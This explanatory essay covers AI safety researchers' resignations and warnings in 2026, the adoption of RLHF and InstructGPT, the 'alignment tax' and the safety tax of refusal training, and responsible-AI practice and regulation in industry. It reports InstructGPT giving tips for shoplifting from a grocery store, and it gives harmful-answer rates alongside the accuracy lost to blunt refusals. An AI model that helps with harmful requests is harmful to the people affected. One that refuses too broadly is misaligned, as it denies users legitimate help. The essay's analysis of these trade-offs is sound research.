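In early September Jacob Coxon, who had also signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on how to train models, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

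Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is difficult to explain as marketing, because it cost him far more than signing a statement would have. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four, while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

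Coxon's claims were narrower than many headlines suggested. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead it to do so. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

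Two of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but gave no figures. In the AI Impacts survey of published researchers, those with the most experience were slightly less worried than the rest, so the pattern Marks described may be limited to AI companies or to the colleagues he talks to.

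Coxon and Hubinger agreed about much of the danger, but Coxon left the industry altogether, while Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, presumably because he thinks he can do more good there. The number of resignations would therefore be a poor measure of how many employees are worried. Resignations also differ in how much they explain. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left earlier in the year with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter's footnotes and closing poem. Coxon's specific complaint about racing is more useful than Sharma's letter for judging a safety proposal.

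Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. After that, an employee who called for slower progress was broadly agreeing with management.

Some researchers still thought management wasn't doing enough. Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, filmed current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the website frominside.ai. Reuters described the videos in a late September article, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded". Participants also said the companies celebrate people who build new models more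 than people who urge caution.

Geoffrey Irving, who took part and has worked at both companies, told Reuters that their idea of pacing was "don't speed up a lot". Irving helped invent debate as an oversight method, but now says a developer doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. He also thinks companies exaggerate how much they need rivals to cooperate first. The feasibility of a slowdown depends partly on how much of that cooperation is needed.

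The videos are useful for learning why some insiders are afraid. The speakers used their own names, and those still employed in the industry took some risk by criticising it. But worried people set up the project to share their concerns with the public, so an unworried engineer had little reason to appear in it, and the videos can't be used to estimate how many insiders are afraid.

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many safety-minded staff left, some could ease the shortage of senior people elsewhere. At its present ratio of mentors to fellows, MATS could train about 60 more people at a time with 50 new mentors, if it had the funding. But the companies would lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

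Departures would also change what later surveys find. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 400 are seriously worried. If 100 of the worried ones leave, the worried share falls from 40% to 33%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

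## Which safety methods engineers adopt

Engineers can use a safety method without accepting the argument that motivated it. Nearly every large developer now trains its chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers, a method that safety researchers helped develop because they worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Methods that cost more and do less for customers have spread more slowly.

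### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant for goals that people can recognise but can't write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to express a well-scrambled egg as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula may reward something nobody wanted. The paper links this difficulty to concerns about misaligned AI, so safety was part of the motive from the start.

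Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip. If two clips score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^*r*₁/(e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂). By this formula, a clip that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training then adjusted the robot's behaviour to raise the predicted score. The robot learned to do a backflip after people had spent about an hour comparing clips.

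In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote four to nine answers to each of many requests. Contractors ranked the answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
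3. The model practised on about 31,000 requests, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model is only a rough substitute for a person's judgment. Tested on contractors whose rankings were not in its training data, it predicted their preferences about 70% of the time.

### Better products or safer ones

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The final stage of InstructGPT's training took under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, so an engineer who wanted happier customers could easily choose feedback training over a bigger model.

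The safety gains were less consistent. When a task required InstructGPT to stick to a given text, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% compared with 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on bias. A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 replied with a list of other questions, while InstructGPT offered a paragraph of tips.

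OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its business customers in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI switched because the new model was much less likely to produce inappropriate output. That reason is commercial as well as safety-related, because businesses don't want a model that insults their customers.

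How much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves safety depends on what the raters reward. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that testers could provoke bad behaviour much more easily from models trained only to be helpful than from models also trained to be harmless. A company can therefore adopt RLHF but miss most of the safety benefit if it doesn't collect the extra ratings needed to train for harmlessness.

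OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. It is disputed how much of this success came from RLHF, since ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and its underlying model had improved since the original GPT-3. But after ChatGPT, engineers no longer needed a safety argument to persuade them to try RLHF.

RLHF was probably ready so early because of safety research, but it spread mostly because it improved products. Some safety researchers regret this because a more useful chatbot attracts investment and speeds up the race to build more capable systems. Defenders reply that other engineers would have developed the method anyway, and that it gave researchers working systems in which to study harder failures. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't directly address the problems that arise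 only with superhuman systems, and those problems are the main reason for research on scalable oversight.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer or better aligned. InstructGPT's was initially large because feedback training made the model worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training. The table shows the largest models' scores, and higher scores are better.

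| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mixture removed the whole tax on the first test and about three-quarters of it on the other two. Without the mixture, a customer who mainly needed translation would have had a good reason to keep the older model. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption".

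A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues had found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that modest alignment measures did not harm the performance of large models. Safety training harmed performance much more in later experiments on reasoning models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained one such model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They compared short, direct refusals with refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning.

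| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With direct refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training.

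Suppose a firm's customers send a million hard questions and 1,000 harmful requests each month. At these rates, direct refusals would prevent about 600 harmful answers and cause about 309,000 more wrong ones. Reasoned refusals would prevent about 300 harmful answers and cause about 71,000 more wrong ones. The firm might accept the extra wrong answers to avoid helping a terrorist, but not to avoid teaching somebody a Spanish swear word, which is Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful request. The wrong answers also affect the firm's own customers, while the victims of a harmful answer may be strangers.

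Safety training sometimes lowers a model's accuracy without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on the reasoned refusals, its accuracy on a science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly.

Alignment also reduces some models' performance more than others'. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment made two small models more truthful, but it lowered one's mathematics score from 82.2 to 65.5 and the other's only from 57.0 to 54.7.

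Researchers are finding ways to reduce the safety tax, the loss of general ability that safety training can cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own way of writing. On one set of examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training, without making the model less safe. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes rewards for safe behaviour that are meant to leave general ability intact. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier fixes still left a slight loss of ability.

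A large drop in performance from refusal training is therefore a reason to look for better training data rather than give up on safety training. But these experiments used fairly small models and mostly measured test scores, and the ambitious proposals have other drawbacks. Debate requires extra computation for every question the judge decides, a formal guarantee requires people to write and check a specification, and a slowdown delays the product. Customers may never notice any benefit, so these methods can't spread the way RLHF did unless they add very little computation, work and delay, or somebody outside the company insists on them.

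### What stops engineers in ordinary firms

The best recent evidence on engineering practice is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety in products, so the review offers little evidence about existential risk. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, averaging 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, averaging about 200. Most studies concerned older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and only nine included anyone in Asia.

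More than 120 of the studies reported that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also reported that practitioners lack the necessary knowledge or training, so at least 80 reported both problems. More than 100 described the available tools and rules as too abstract. These numbers count studies, so they don't show what share of engineers face each problem.

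Lack of time and lack of authority often go together. Product teams set the schedule and budget, and the people checking for bias or privacy problems have to work within them. Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said that short deadlines limited them to superficial checks. Those who ask for a delay or more money often meet resistance from managers. These problems are worse at start-ups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

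Marta, an invented engineer at a telephone company, shows why unclear requirements matter. Her company's policy requires models to be "fair", and her model decides which complaints get a call back. Of 100 complaints from older customers, 60 are serious, compared with 30 of 100 from younger ones. The model calls back 90% of the serious cases in each group and nobody else, so 54 older customers and 27 younger ones get a call.

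The model is fair by a measure called equal opportunity, because a serious complaint is equally likely to lead to a call in both groups. It looks unfair by another measure, disparate impact, because younger customers get calls at half the rate of older ones, below the 80% minimum in a common rule of thumb. The policy doesn't specify which measure Marta should use. Deng and colleagues report that many engineers don't understand the difference between the two, and that some ran every measure in a toolkit and then picked results to justify the model.

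Better tools would help only partly. Most existing tools check a finished model's output, but the problem may lie in how people chose or labelled the data. Engineers who build on another company's model often can't inspect that data.

Disbelief seems to have become less important. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, and some said their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies were more aware of these issues. The 26 practitioners whom Vaast (2025) interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. More companies also set up regular fairness tests and specialist jobs.

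These studies probably understate disbelief, because someone who thinks responsible AI is a waste of time has little reason to give an interview about it. They also concern familiar faults such as bias, and an engineer who tests for bias may still think extinction from AI is science fiction. But even engineers who are convinced often can't act, so persuading engineers of the value of ambitious proposals would not be enough to get those proposals into use.

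### Requirements from outside

Law and public commitments can make a company adopt a practice whatever its engineers think. The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review often cited legal risk to win support from managers. Privacy ranked first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities, which is consistent with the strong influence of existing privacy laws.

The largest AI developers now face three sets of requirements: two state laws, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a set of federal commitments, described in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

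| | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027 |
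| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies will form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls | By 31 December 2026 |
| | The same companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | By 31 January 2027 |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their engineers will have to supply information for frameworks, incident reports and audits even if they think the risks are exaggerated. Marta's employer has no such duties because it doesn't develop frontier models.

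None of these requirements obliges a company to use a particular ambitious method, such as formal guarantees or full reverse engineering. Each company writes its own safety framework, a document explaining how it will manage serious risks, so a cautious legal department may prefer to promise little.

### Real use or paperwork

Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation sets up committees and writes documents that satisfy a regulator but change little else. They cite Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, which found that companies' compliance structures could become detached from real reform. Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy.

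Studies of finance, healthcare and personnel departments found that organisations often formally required fairness testing for AI but rarely assigned enough experts to do it. Practitioners elsewhere feared that their own reviews were turning into box-ticking. But some German practitioners described established procedures, shaped partly by regulation, for explaining models' decisions. Companies have also hired staff and written internal policies in anticipation of new laws that no one could yet enforce.

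This is decent evidence that legal pressure changes what companies organise, but not that it reduces harm. Most of the 161 studies relied on what practitioners told researchers. Only three observed people at work in a structured way, and only two ran controlled experiments. A stronger study would compare similar products before and after a legal deadline, or on either side of a revenue threshold, and count how often a review changed or delayed a release.

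Outside review can at least produce real disagreement, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report did. But the White House commitments don't guarantee such reviews. According to Stan, the commitments set no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anybody has examined a model.
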